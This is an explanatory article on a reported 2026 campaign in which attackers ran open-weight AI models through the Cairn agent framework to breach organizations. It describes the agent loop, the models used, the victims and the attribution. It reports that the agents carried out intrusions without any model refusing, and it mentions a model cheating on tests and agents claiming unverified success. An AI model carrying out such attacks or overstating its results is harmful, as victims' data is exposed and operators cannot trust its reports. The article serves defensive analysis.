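# The Cairn campaign reported by Unit 42: AI-run attacks on 19 organizations, 10 of them breached

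## Who published the report and what it claims

The Cairn campaign is a series of computer intrusions in August and September 2026 in which Chinese-speaking attackers used AI models for most of the hands-on work. They directed the models through Cairn, a free program written for security testing and similar problems. Public knowledge of the campaign comes from *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors*, which Unit 42, the threat-research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, published on 12 November 2026.

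Unit 42 counted 25 operations, each a task that a person gave Cairn with a starting point and a goal. The attackers targeted at least 19 organizations in these operations, most of them in the fields listed in the report's title. Unit 42 found unauthorized access or retrieval of data at 10 of the organizations, according to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026). Unit 42 did not name the victims and gave only descriptions, such as "a semiconductor company" or "a U.S. teachers' union".

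These numbers can't be used to calculate a success rate. The researchers could not match every operation to a target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), so "10 out of 25" would compare organizations with operations. "10 out of 19" compares organizations with organizations, but 19 is a minimum. "Breached" covers both attackers who got in but took nothing and attackers who took a database. EconoTimes noted that Unit 42 had not established that the attackers copied every record they reached.

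### Some terms

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. For example, a bank might hire a security firm to try to break into its online banking, stop at an agreed point, and report the weaknesses it finds. Criminals use much the same techniques, so a tool that works well for testers usually works well for them too.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools and chooses each next step based on the results. When asked to check a website for outdated software, an ordinary chatbot writes out instructions, while an agent runs the scan itself. If the scan shows that the login page uses an old version of a program, the agent looks up the known flaws in that version and, if its task calls for it, tries to exploit one.

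The model by itself only produces text. An agent framework is the software that passes it the task, runs the commands it writes and stores the results for the next step. Cairn and Hermes Agent are both agent frameworks. IT Brew, a trade publication, described how a different Chinese-speaking attacker used Hermes Agent in a case that Unit 42 made public in July 2026.

Cairn does not include an AI model. The attackers connected it to models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, called open-source. The more precise term is open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use or shut it off. This is useful to defenders too. In July 2026 the startup Hugging Face used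 GLM-5.2, the Zhipu model that ran about half of the Cairn operations, to analyze data while dealing with a rogue agent built on OpenAI technology, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

### Where Cairn came from

The account "oritera" publishes Cairn on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. According to *Cairn*, a listing by the software agency DEV.co, the project started in April 2026 and version 0.2.1 came out on 10 May. The tool was about four months old when the attackers began.

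It is less certain who is behind the account. ara.so's *Cairn AI Automated Penetration Testing System* (2026), a third-party description, credits the team Bytex@起零衍迹实验室. The project's own page, oritera's *Cairn*, does not name the author, referring only to a "me" whom companies can contact about a commercial license.

Cairn's developers present it as a general engine for solving problems where someone knows the starting point and the goal but not the path between them. In a penetration test, the starting point is a machine's address and the goal might be control of that machine. The developers argue that a mathematical proof is the same kind of problem, and they describe penetration testing as the first field in which they have validated the engine. A model works toward the goal one step at a time and records each finding for later steps.

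That validation was a Chinese contest, the AI penetration testing challenge of the second Tencent Cloud Hackathon. According to the *Cairn* documentation, the developers' team was the only one of 610 to solve all 54 problems, and it finished third overall. The developers say they first got the whole system running at four in the morning on the day of the contest. These claims are self-reported, and contest problems are designed to be solvable, while a company's real network may have no flaw that Cairn can exploit. Still, the result suggests that Cairn could find and exploit flaws with little tailoring some months before the attackers in Unit 42's report began using it.

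Cairn's license, the GNU AGPLv3, lets anyone use, copy and change the program, but anyone who distributes a changed version or offers one to users over a network must make the changed source code available. Businesses that want to avoid this requirement can ask for the commercial license. The developers state in a disclaimer that users need explicit authorization for every system they test and are solely responsible for their actions.

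None of this could have stopped the attackers, who could download the code without anyone's approval. Zorz reported that they ran a customized version from a server in Hong Kong, with a set of exploitation skills that the public project lacks. Cairn's developers therefore wrote only part of the software used against the 19 organizations.

### What kind of document the report is

Unit 42 publishes research on attackers and also works for organizations that have been attacked. CyberScoop described one case that Unit 42 investigated for a customer. The intruder had used an agent framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in under 10 hours. Unit 42's parent company earns its money from security products and services. Unit 42 lists thirteen of them beside the text of the Cairn report, including its incident-response service and "Unit 42 Continuous Frontier AI Defense".

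The publisher gains when readers worry about AI-run attacks, so it is likely to pick striking cases and describe them dramatically, though that is less serious than inventing them. On one important point, Unit 42 was less alarming than it could have been. According to Zorz, it thought AI had increased the volume and coverage of the exploitation without making it more complex, and that familiar measures such as patching still work.

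A criminal court hears the accused and applies a fixed standard of proof before it reaches a verdict. Threat-intelligence reports like this one often read like verdicts but lack both safeguards, and Unit 42 identifies the accused only by a label. A disclosure by a victim would carry a different sort of weight, because the victim can inspect its own systems and may have a legal duty to tell people whose data leaked. The report does not name the 10 breached organizations, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they agree with it. It also did not have to pass peer review, in which independent referees examine the methods before publication. Security companies keep most of their raw data private, partly to protect victims and partly because the data is valuable to them.

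Unit 42's published Attribution Framework grades each piece of evidence from A to F for the reliability of the source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Data from the company's own sensors starts with an A for reliability. The top credibility grade, "confirmed", requires confirmation by other independent sources. Without confirmation from a victim, a government or a rival firm, a reader applying the scale to the Cairn report could grade its credibility no higher than 2, "probably true".

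The press coverage doesn't change the grade, because Zorz, Jones and EconoTimes all relay Unit 42's findings. Their articles don't independently confirm that 19 organizations were attacked. Zorz published in the same minute as Unit 42, presumably from an advance copy.

### What "CL-STA-1238" stands for

Unit 42 tracks the activity as CL-STA-1238. Unit 42's *It's All in the Name* explains the parts of this label. "CL" is short for cluster, a group of incidents that analysts connect through shared tools, servers or methods. "STA" means the motivation is state-backed. The other options are "CRI" for criminal, "MIX" for mixed and "UNK" for unknown. The number is a serial number that goes up by one with each new cluster.

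Unit 42 assigns "STA", the middle part of the cluster's name, based on a hypothesis about motive, and says in its framework that a cluster does not need high-confidence attribution. The researchers judged with moderate confidence that the activity was intelligence collection with a connection to China, but EconoTimes reported that their evidence did not confirm involvement by the Chinese government.

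A cluster is also the lowest of Unit 42's three levels. Once analysts are confident that a single actor is responsible, normally after at least six months of observation, they promote the cluster to a temporary threat group with the prefix "TGR". In Unit 42's hypothetical example, analysts first label attacks on American medical facilities CL-UNK-0042. They then find that the attackers share phishing infrastructure and malware with a second cluster, so they merge the two into TGR-STA-0051. At the third level, which requires high confidence, the group gets a proper name that includes a constellation. Ursa stands for Russia, so a Russian espionage group might be named "Dancing Ursa".

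The Cairn operations span two months, so under these rules they would probably have a number rather than a name. News reports freely call them a "campaign", but Unit 42 uses that word for activity it understands better than a cluster. A campaign implies coordinated activity with a defined objective, while a cluster is a few pieces of evidence that seem related. Other security companies may know the same attackers by other names, since each defines its groups using data the others cannot see.

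### How Unit 42 came to see the attackers' records

Much of the detail in Unit 42's account comes from the attackers' side. Cairn logs its own work, and EconoTimes attributed the findings about the teachers' union to those logs. This evidence is unusually direct, because an investigator at one victim would see only the traffic that reached that network, not the instructions the operators typed or their other targets.

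Neither Zorz nor EconoTimes explains how Unit 42 obtained the logs. Other cases from the same months suggest that the attackers probably left them exposed. In the July case that IT Brew covered, the attacker's agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory, and Unit 42 read the configuration files and chat logs there. On 10 September, Amazon's security team found a different Cairn user's publicly accessible server and could view the platform's history, including prompts, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026).

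This kind of carelessness seems common among Cairn's users. In *Inside Cairn*, a study for the security company NorForge, Snorre (2026) searched the internet for Cairn control panels and found more than 20 that were open and probably belonged to malicious operators. Anyone with the address could read the targets, the weaknesses the agents had found and stolen passwords.

One of the images that Palo Alto Networks supplied does not fit well with the open-server explanation. Zorz's caption identifies it as the attackers' Cairn login page, which an open panel would not have. The attackers may have added the page later, or the logs may have been unprotected elsewhere on the server. Unit 42 may also have received the logs from a hosting company, a partner or a government. The open server is therefore only a reasonable guess by analogy.

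If Unit 42 saw the contents of one server, its totals, including the 25 operations, cover only that server, and the same people could have run other operations elsewhere. That would not be unusual, since Snorre linked 14 panels, with over 1,100 attack projects between them, to a single Chinese-speaking group.

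## What the attackers' records show about how the operations ran

Cairn can't work without its logs, because each step begins with an AI model reading what earlier steps found. An investigator who obtains the logs can therefore follow an operation roughly as the models did.

### Cairn's loop

According to Zorz, the software runs a loop once a person has entered the starting point and the goal. A model reviews the confirmed findings, picks one action and carries it out, and the framework saves the result as a new fact. This repeats until the model concludes that it has reached the goal, the model runs out of options, or the operator stops the loop.

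The project's documentation, *Cairn*, describes a shared board that holds everything. A confirmed finding is a "fact", and a direction that a model has proposed but not yet tried is an "intent". People can also add advice to the board as a "hint", which the models take in the next time they read it.

The AI agents that do the work in Cairn are called "workers". At the start, a worker tries to solve the whole problem directly. If that fails, a worker reads the entire board and proposes new intents if it judges that the goal hasn't been reached. Other workers each take one intent, explore it and report one fact. No worker has a permanent specialty, and workers coordinate only through the board, never by messaging each other.

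Zorz's "one next action" simplifies this a little. Several workers can run at once on the same operation, each exploring a different intent. A single action can also be large, because Cairn runs its models inside existing coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which can issue a series of commands before reporting back. One fact on the board may therefore represent a lot of activity.

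### A harmless example

Suppose someone wants to know what year an old family photograph was taken. The starting point is a scan of the picture, and the goal is "find the year".

The first worker tries to answer outright and fails, but it records that the picture shows a number 7 tram passing a bakery. A worker then reads the board and proposes two intents, to find out when the number 7 ran and when the bakery opened. One worker records that the tram line closed in 1958, and another records that the bakery opened in 1956. That leaves three possible years, and the workers have no more intents to propose.

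The owner of the photograph then adds a hint that the baby in the pram is an aunt born in March 1957. A worker reads the hint, notes that the baby looks a few months old, concludes that the year is 1957 and marks the goal as met.

The owner typed two short lines and one hint, and the workers did all the other work. But if one of them misread the sign above the bakery and looked up the wrong shop, the wrong opening date would be recorded on the board as a fact. Later workers would build on it, and the record would still end with the goal marked as met.

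### The attackers' version of Cairn

The attackers ran a fork, a separately developed copy of a public program. According to Zorz, they added a skill pack called "AIScan Runner Skills" to it on their Hong Kong server. In agent software, a skill is usually a set of written instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with small programs attached, so the model doesn't have to work out the method from scratch.

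Cairn's developers were proud of having competed in the Tencent contest without such specialized material, but the attackers evidently thought it was worth adding. It is hard to say whether the pack helped, because the press accounts mention no comparison with similar operations run without it.

The attackers probably also added the login page in Palo Alto Networks' image. *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login* (slabb, 2026) reports that a developer read Cairn's source code, ran a copy with its attack mode off, and found that the public version ships without a login.

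The attackers altered the program, so its public documentation is only an approximate guide to what they ran. Zorz's description of the loop broadly matches the documentation, but the attackers could have changed details such as how many workers ran at once or how the software determined that an operation was finished.

It is also unclear where the models ran. According to Cairn's setup instructions, the user supplies the address of a model service and a key to it, so the Hong Kong server could have sent its requests to models hosted elsewhere. The largest of the three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, would have been easier to use this way. It needs far more computing power than an ordinary rented server has, with 1.6 trillion parameters according to Observatory Agent Phenomenology, a website that collects AI news. If the attackers did rent access, the company hosting the models may have its own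 records of the same operations, which would be useful for checking Cairn's.

### Which models the attackers used

Zhipu's GLM 5.2 ran 13 of the 25 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash ran eight, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran four. None of the models refused the tasks.

All three models were only months old. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, began releasing GLM 5.2 on 13 June 2026, and within a week it led the rankings of openly available models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. DeepSeek had released both V4 models in late April. According to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, V4 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks. So the attackers had good models and didn't need access to the closed American ones.

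Zorz reported that the attackers appear to have compared models and switched to V4 Pro for repeat attempts on targets where V4 Flash had failed. Pro is more than five times the size of Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be more capable but cost more to run. Trying the cheaper model first is a sensible way to save money. The repeat attempts also help explain why Unit 42 counted more operations than organizations.

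A table of successes by model would be misleading. The operators used Pro on targets where Flash had already failed, so a low success rate for Pro might only mean that its targets were harder. But Pro may also have had an advantage if the operators gave it Flash's findings. Pro ran only four operations, so one lucky success would change its success rate by 25 percentage points.

### How long the operations lasted

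The shortest operations took about 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours. Neither Zorz nor EconoTimes gives a typical length, so it is unclear whether most ended within an hour or ran for days.

Human attackers could keep going for fifty hours only by working in shifts, while software can continue for as long as someone pays for it. A worker that joins in the fortieth hour can read the facts from the first on the shared board. Continuing after repeated failures sometimes works. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reported a separate case in which agents directed by Cairn exploited a zero-day, a flaw with no fix available at the time, after a day of failed attempts.

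An operation's length doesn't show whether it succeeded or how much work the agent did. A 20-minute operation may have ended because the agent quickly found a default password or because it had nothing left to try. The agent may also have spent much of an operation waiting for a slow server or for its operator to return.

The overlap between operations matters more than the length of any one of them. According to Zorz, Unit 42 believes that a single operator or a small team ran everything, with simultaneous attempts against 19 organizations within two weeks. Cairn suits this because it normally gives each project its own isolated workspace. If an operator needed ten minutes to set up each task, 25 tasks would take a little over four hours of human work, however long the agents ran afterwards. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat research, told Jones that tools like Cairn let attackers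 "hit more targets faster".

### What people did

The four hours in that example do not include preparation. Someone had to modify Cairn, assemble the skill pack, connect the models and decide which organizations to attack. EconoTimes reported that a person then set the target and goal for each operation and could step in while it ran. In many of the successful cases, the operator typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

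One task, aimed at a supplier of semiconductor equipment, came with much more information. Zorz reported that it included the addresses of the company's VPN gateways, the names of user groups, and shared group passwords for several sites. Employees use a VPN gateway to reach the internal network from outside, so the agents in this operation started out knowing where to connect and had passwords that might let them in. Zorz concluded that someone had gathered this information beforehand.

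It is less clear how the attackers obtained the prior research they supplied. They may have done it by hand, bought the details from criminals who trade in them, or taken them from an earlier operation run by AI. In the last case, AI did part of the work that appears to be human. EconoTimes wrote that operators "sometimes" supplied prior research, which suggests that they did so for more than one task.

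Attackers can also automate the choice of targets. According to Snorre, the Chinese-speaking group with 14 open Cairn panels appears to have automated much of the supply of tasks. In a typical task, the agents received a batch of online shops and a note that a browser-control program had already checked that each one accepted orders. Nothing in the accounts of Unit 42's report suggests that the attackers behind CL-STA-1238 automated target selection. With 19 organizations, most of them in a few specialized fields, they could easily have picked each one by hand.

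### In what sense the attacks were autonomous

Unit 42's title includes "Autonomous AI," and its one-line summary says that attackers used Cairn "to autonomously breach" their targets. "Autonomous" is a fair description of what happened after the attackers gave an instruction, because the models chose the steps, carried them out, and changed course when something failed. The attackers themselves started the campaign and picked the victims.

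Unit 42 also uses the word in this narrow sense in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, which covers a ransomware case. It describes "a human attacker" who used AI to breach a company's network "autonomously". That attacker was involved enough to discuss the methods during negotiations.

It is less clear how autonomous the Cairn operations were. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in an earlier espionage campaign, with people stepping in at four to six critical points per target, according to the news site HSToday. The press accounts of the Cairn operations contain no such figures. Operators could step in, but we can't infer from that how often they did. An agent that works for 20 minutes from a one-line goal with no hints is acting with a lot of independence, while one that runs for 50 hours and gets a hint every hour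 is more like a closely supervised junior employee.

If the attackers' version of Cairn still handled hints the way the public one does, it put them on the same board as the facts, so someone with the logs should be able to count them. The number of hints per operation would be a better indication of how independently the AI worked than the word "autonomous".

It would probably also be more useful than a percentage. "90 percent of the work" could refer to commands, hours or decisions, and the share would be very different for each. Choosing the target is only one of perhaps thousands of decisions, but an attack can't happen without it.

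### How far to trust the logs

Some parts of the record are more reliable than others, depending on who or what wrote them. Ordinary software orders the entries and records the time, and it is unlikely to get either wrong. The operator typed the goal. The attackers kept these records for their own use, so they had little motive to falsify them. The logs are therefore some of the best evidence available in this field of which model ran, what it was told to do, and when it started and stopped.

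The records show much less about the attackers' motives. A goal such as "obtain the member database" shows what the operator wanted from one target, but a government spy, a contractor or a thief who sells data could have typed it. The logs also leave out whatever happened outside Cairn, including the research on the VPN gateways and anything the attackers did with the data later. In the July case, Unit 42 found that the attackers were coordinating several AI platforms, so the log of any one of them would have covered only part of the work.

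The most serious doubt is whether the reported successes are real. The *Cairn* documentation defines a fact as a "confirmed, objective finding", but in the public version the worker that explored an intent also reports what it found, and the software posts that report on the board without a separate check. A model then judges whether the facts meet the goal. Snorre saw one attack, on a major American online retailer, that ended with the words "GOAL MET" and the claim that the agents had planted a web shell, a hidden page that lets an attacker control the server. That claim may well be true, but it rests on a model's judgment of work that models did.

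*Pentest-AI*, another open-source testing tool, lets the model lead the investigation but uses an independent program to check its findings. Findings that the program can't prove keep the label "candidate", and proven ones come with the network traffic that proved them. This description comes from the project's own advertising, so it may overstate how well the checks work. Still, the need for such a checker suggests that models' reports of success aren't dependable.

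There is some direct evidence that they aren't. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated, fabricated output sometimes made the attacks less effective, according to AI CERTs, a certification company and not a strong source. A more recent example is GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM 5.2, which ran most of the Cairn operations. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in some tests and carried out multistage attacks successfully in others. Cheating isn't the same as inventing a result, since the answers were correct, and GLM 5.2 may behave differently. But a correct result doesn't prove that a model reached it in the way its task required.

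Unlike dating photographs, hacking soon exposes an agent's false findings, since an invented password, for example, won't open an account. A long chain of steps that each depend on the last is therefore more believable than a single claim of success at the end. Some results also leave traces outside the log that an investigator can look for, such as a new account on the victim's system.

The wording of the findings suggests that Unit 42 had different kinds of evidence for different victims. EconoTimes wrote that Unit 42 found unauthorized administrator accounts on a semiconductor company's production system, but that at the teachers' union it found logs documenting access. Unit 42's own carefully worded sentence about the union, which Zorz quoted, begins "The framework logged access to". If the difference in wording is deliberate, the evidence is stronger for some of the 10 breaches than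 for others.

The true number of breaches among these operations could also be higher than 10. A model may overlook a password it has already collected, and an operator who stops an operation early leaves no final verdict.

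## Which sectors were targeted and what the attackers obtained

The operators chose the targets themselves, and 14 of the 19 known organizations fall into three groups. Zorz reported that seven are in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three work in defense or defense policy, and four work in human rights and civil society.

### The three groups

The semiconductor supply chain includes chipmakers and the companies that sell them machines, gases, silicon wafers and design software. The equipment supplier whose VPN details the attackers had in advance is presumably one of these companies. "Advanced manufacturing" is a looser term that could cover anything from aircraft engines to industrial robots.

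The defense group also includes different kinds of organizations. A company that builds radar has designs and test results, while an institute that studies defense policy mostly has drafts, correspondence and the contact details of the people it works with. The one documented defense case involves a policy program, although Unit 42's title refers to the defense sector as a whole.

Civil society usually means organizations that are independent of government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and professional associations. None of the documented breaches involves a human rights organization, so it is unclear whether the attackers breached one.

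Jones said the campaign targeted key American sectors. The teachers' union is American, and the defense-policy program had users with American military and government addresses. The locations of the other organizations are mostly unclear, so some of the 19 may be outside the United States.

### The targets outside the three groups

Subtracting 14 from 19 leaves five organizations outside the three groups, but the real number could be higher. Unit 42 counted at least 19 targets, and any beyond those 19 might also fall outside the groups. The groups may also overlap. For example, if Unit 42 counted a maker of military chips under both semiconductors and defense, the three groups would contain only 13 organizations, leaving six outside them.

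The standards body and the teachers' union, two of the documented victims, may be among the five targets outside the three groups. Zorz doesn't say where Unit 42 put either of them. The standards body could belong in the semiconductor group if it sets standards for chips, and many people would count a union as civil society. That leaves at least three targets with no reported details, not even a sector, or at least five if both victims belong to the three groups. About a quarter of the known targets might not fit the pattern, which matters for working out who was behind the attacks.

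It is also impossible to say which sector did worst. The attackers breached at least one of the seven semiconductor and manufacturing organizations and possibly all seven, since those seven and the other three documented victims would add up to the 10 breached organizations.

### The standards body

An industry standards body is an organization where companies agree on technical rules, such as the dimensions of a connector, so that products from different makers work together. Members typically comment on a draft and then vote on it.

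The attackers obtained dozens of valid credentials at this organization by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They also overwrote a document in a live ballot, using a cloud storage location that let people save files without logging in. Other flaws let them log in as any customer and control meeting and voting functions.

This is the only documented case in which the attackers changed a victim's documents. An attacker can change what members think they are voting on by replacing a ballot document, and may be able to vote by logging in as a voter. But neither Zorz nor EconoTimes reports that the attackers changed a vote or rewrote a standard.

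How serious the incident was depends on what the new file contained. The agent may only have saved a line of test text to check that it could write there, as penetration testers sometimes do. Members would soon notice a ballot document containing only test text, but they might miss one altered number in a long specification.

If the credentials belonged to engineers at member companies, and some of those engineers used the same password at work, the attackers may also have gained a way into those companies' systems. No one has reported that this happened.

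### The teachers' union

A flaw in how the union's system created accounts let the attackers generate valid sessions. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a temporary pass so they don't have to retype the password on every page. The session lasts as long as that pass is valid, and anyone who can generate a valid pass can get in without a password.

According to Cairn's logs, the agents gained access to more than a million member records, staff password hashes, and about 31,000 contacts in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which an organization uses to store people's contact details and notes on its dealings with them.

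A password hash is a scrambled version of a password. Sites store hashes so that they can check logins without keeping the passwords themselves. An attacker who has a hash can't simply unscramble it, but can guess passwords, scramble each guess the same way and look for a match. This method quickly finds short, common passwords, but long random ones are practically safe from it.

The million member records are by far the largest number in the coverage, but the count is a poor measure of harm because a record might contain only a name and a school, or also a home address and the bank details for paying dues. Jones called the records personal data, which fits either case. Fewer than a million people could be affected if the union keeps duplicate entries.

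There are probably far fewer staff hashes, but an intruder might find them more useful because a staff password could open systems that hold information about every member rather than just one.

### The semiconductor company

At a semiconductor company, the attackers found a working credential by brute force, trying many passwords until one worked. They used it to gain new administrator accounts and a persistent API token.

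The credential was for a production system. Zorz and EconoTimes probably use "production" in the software sense, meaning a live system that staff or customers use rather than a test copy, though at a chip company it could also refer to factory equipment. If they do mean the software sense, the system could be anything from a customer portal to a store of chip designs, and the importance of the breach depends heavily on which it was.

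An API token works like a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. A persistent token keeps working until it expires or somebody cancels it, so the intruders could have kept their access even if the company had changed the guessed password.

This is the clearest evidence of lasting control in any of the documented cases, but it is not evidence of theft. Neither Zorz nor EconoTimes mentions stolen designs, customer lists or email from this company. The attackers may have been preparing to come back later. They may also have taken data through the new accounts without using Cairn, in which case the theft would not appear in Cairn's logs. It is also possible that Unit 42 left out details that would identify the company.

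### The defense-policy program

The attackers also found an open registration endpoint, a web address that normally handles new sign-ups, tied to a defense-policy program. It exposed about 500 user records, some with email addresses ending in .mil or .gov. The American military uses .mil, and American government bodies from federal to local use .gov.

"Some" could mean five addresses or 400. The list's sensitivity also depends on what people were signing up for, since a closed briefing for officers would be more sensitive than a public webinar. Even a list that isn't sensitive could help someone write convincing fraudulent emails, because the sender would know about a program the recipients had joined.

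The records came from a sign-up system, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that the attackers reached a military or government network. When an officer registers for an outside event with a .mil address, the organizer stores that address and is the one who has to keep it secure.

### The six other breaches

The remaining six breached organizations have no public description. Their cases may differ from the published examples, which are probably the most striking. In some of them, the attackers may have obtained only one employee's password or a handful of records.

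Zorz described what the attackers knew beforehand about the semiconductor equipment supplier but didn't say whether they breached it, so the supplier may or may not be one of the six.

### Whether the attackers copied the data

In its sentence about the union, Unit 42 mentions only access, so Jones's statement that the hackers "exposed" more than a million records may not mean that they stole them. Unit 42's count of 10 breached organizations doesn't show whether they did, because it can include organizations where the attackers took nothing.

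Access to a database doesn't prove that an intruder copied it. A query for the number of members returns only a count, so an agent could look at three records and truthfully report access to a million.

The press accounts do not give the operator's goal for the union. If it was to find out whether the member database was reachable, a count and a few sample records would have been enough. If it was to obtain the database, the agents would have had to download it, or wrongly conclude that they had.

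The agents could feasibly have copied every record. If each record took up a kilobyte, or about a thousand characters, a million records would total one gigabyte, which an ordinary internet connection can transfer in a few minutes. If the flaw gave the agents only one record at a time, copying would have taken longer. At ten records a second, a million would take about 28 hours, still well within the length of the longest Cairn operations.

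The best evidence of copying would be the data itself on the attackers' server or a record of a large transfer out of the union's systems. The case for copying is somewhat stronger at the defense-policy program because only 500 records were involved. A website could send that many in one reply, which would have given the agent a copy even if no one had asked for one.

Whether an intruder copied records or only accessed them can affect whether the people in those records are notified. Most American states require organizations to notify people when an intruder acquires certain personal data, such as Social Security numbers, but only some require it when the intruder only accessed the data. A union that found signs of access but not of copying might therefore have to notify members in one state but not in another.

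### Whether any victim has confirmed a breach

No victim appears to have publicly confirmed a breach connected to this campaign. This is only weak evidence against Unit 42's account, because organizations rarely disclose breaches voluntarily and often investigate for months before notifying anyone.

A victim may also have confirmed its breach in a notice that readers can't connect to Cairn. Breach notices tend to refer to "an unauthorized party" and a range of dates, and the organization may not know which software the intruder used. The union could have already sent its members a letter about an incident in August or September that doesn't mention Cairn or Unit 42.

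### The kinds of flaw the attackers used

The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses. Zorz listed six kinds but did not say how often each occurred, so matching them to particular victims takes some guesswork.

The flaw in the union's account creation seems to be an authentication bypass, which is a way to get around a system's identity check.

An insecure direct object reference is a failure to check whether a person is entitled to the item they ask for. For example, a hotel's website has this flaw if a guest who can see the bill for their own booking, number 5012, can also see a stranger's bill by asking for booking 5013. The booking number is the "reference" and the bill is the "object".

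Mass assignment happens when a site saves everything a user sends, including settings that users should never control. A library's sign-up form might ask only for a name and address, while the database also records whether the person is on staff. If the software copies whatever it receives into the database, a new reader could register as staff. Zorz's full term was "mass-assignment privilege escalation", where privilege escalation means gaining more rights than the system's owner intended.

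Weak credentials are easy to guess, and default credentials are the ones a product comes with, which owners often forget to change. Passwords like these are probably why the password spraying at the standards body and the brute force at the semiconductor company succeeded.

An API, or application programming interface, lets programs send each other requests and data. Cloud services use APIs for nearly everything, including storing files and creating accounts. An exposed cloud API is one that strangers can reach from the internet but shouldn't be able to. The storage location that the attackers used to overwrite the ballot document may be an example.

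The last kind is old public CVEs, which are known software flaws numbered in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The older flaws usually have fixes that the affected organization has not installed. None of the documented breaches clearly involves an old CVE.

A familiar kind of flaw can still be hard to find. A scanner can check a program's version number against the CVE catalog in seconds. But noticing that one guest can see another's bill requires understanding what a bill is and who should see it, so traditionally a person has had to click through the site to find such a flaw. Mass assignment flaws and many authentication bypasses are also hard for a scanner to find, because they often arise in an organization's own code, which no catalog covers.

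Language models can do this kind of reading on many sites at once, which would explain why Unit 42 saw broader attacks but not more complex ones.

### How many of the attacks succeeded

The attackers breached 10 of the 19 known targets (53 percent). The number of successful operations is less certain, but we can work out limits for it with a few assumptions.

If each of the 25 operations had one target, there were exactly 19 targets, and each breach came from a single operation, then between 40 and 64 percent of the operations succeeded. At least 10 succeeded, one for each breached organization, and at most 16 did, because the nine organizations that were not breached account for at least nine failures.

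The upper limit of 16 successful operations is probably too high, because it assumes that all six extra operations succeeded. The attackers apparently retried some targets with DeepSeek V4 Pro after V4 Flash had failed, and each of those targets adds at least one failure to the nine. With two such targets, at most 14 operations succeeded (56 percent). If all four Pro operations were retries on different targets, the maximum is 12 (48 percent).

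The share of organizations breached would also change if there were more than 19 targets. Some of the operations that Unit 42 could not match to a target may have targeted organizations missing from the count. If each operation had one target, there were at most 25 targets. The table shows the share breached if the number of breached organizations stays at 10.

| Targets | Share of organizations breached | Operations that could have succeeded |
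|---|---|---|
| 19 | 53% | 10 to 16 (40% to 64%) |
| 21 | 48% | 10 to 14 (40% to 56%) |
| 23 | 43% | 10 to 12 (40% to 48%) |
| 25 | 40% | 10 (40%) |

The last row is an extreme case in which each of the 25 operations had a different target. The table also assumes that the attackers failed against every target missing from Unit 42's count. If they breached all six extra organizations in the last row, the share breached would be 16 of 25, or 64 percent.

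One target per operation is an assumption. Zeljka Zorz reported that in the separate case Amazon investigated, the operator gave the agents a list of addresses at several universities, and the agents used the same flaw in more than one session. If any of the 25 operations began with a similar list, there could have been more than 25 targets. With 40 targets, for example, 10 breaches would be a rate of 25 percent. But the operators' instructions were short and often included just one domain name, which suggests that most of the successful operations had a single target.

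Even an exact rate would give equal weight to the breach involving the 500 sign-up records and the one involving administrator accounts on the semiconductor company's live system.

The breach rate would also be a poor guide to an ordinary company's risk. The operators chose whom to attack, possibly favoring organizations that looked poorly defended, and they already had passwords for at least one target. In the July case, Unit 42 could confirm only three successes among more than 460 targets, according to IT Brew. Even if the attackers had picked the 19 organizations at random, the sample is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for the true breach rate would run from about 29 to 76 percent.

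## The evidence that the campaign was Chinese intelligence collection

Zorz quoted Unit 42 as assessing "with moderate confidence that this activity represents China-nexus intelligence collection". According to EconoTimes, the researchers pointed to the Chinese-language instructions, the Chinese AI models and the choice of targets, but did not think this evidence confirmed the Chinese government's involvement.

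### What "moderate confidence" means

The term "moderate confidence" comes from government intelligence work. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence defined it in an annex to its January 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. It means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher grade. High confidence generally requires high-quality information from several sources, and even then the judgment can be wrong.

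In the same report, for example, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that the Russian government had wanted to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

A grade of "moderate confidence" describes how good the evidence is, not how likely the conclusion is to be true, so it can't be turned into "60 percent likely". Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly, for example, can be highly confident that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Under American intelligence standards, analysts should not put a confidence grade and a probability in the same sentence. Unit 42, a private company, doesn't have to follow these definitions, though it probably means something similar.

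Unit 42 gave the same grade to an earlier judgment that the attackers behind CL-STA-1087, a cluster that attacked military organizations in Southeast Asia, operated out of China. VPN Central's *China-linked hackers quietly targeted Southeast Asian military systems for years, researchers say* lists the evidence as working hours that matched China's time zone, China-based cloud services, and Simplified Chinese in parts of the attackers' control system. Most of that evidence concerns location. In the Cairn case, the grade also covers a judgment about purpose.

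### Four claims in one phrase

Headlines about "Chinese hackers" tend to merge four claims: that the operators read Chinese, that they were in China or linked to it, that they were collecting intelligence, and that a state directed them.

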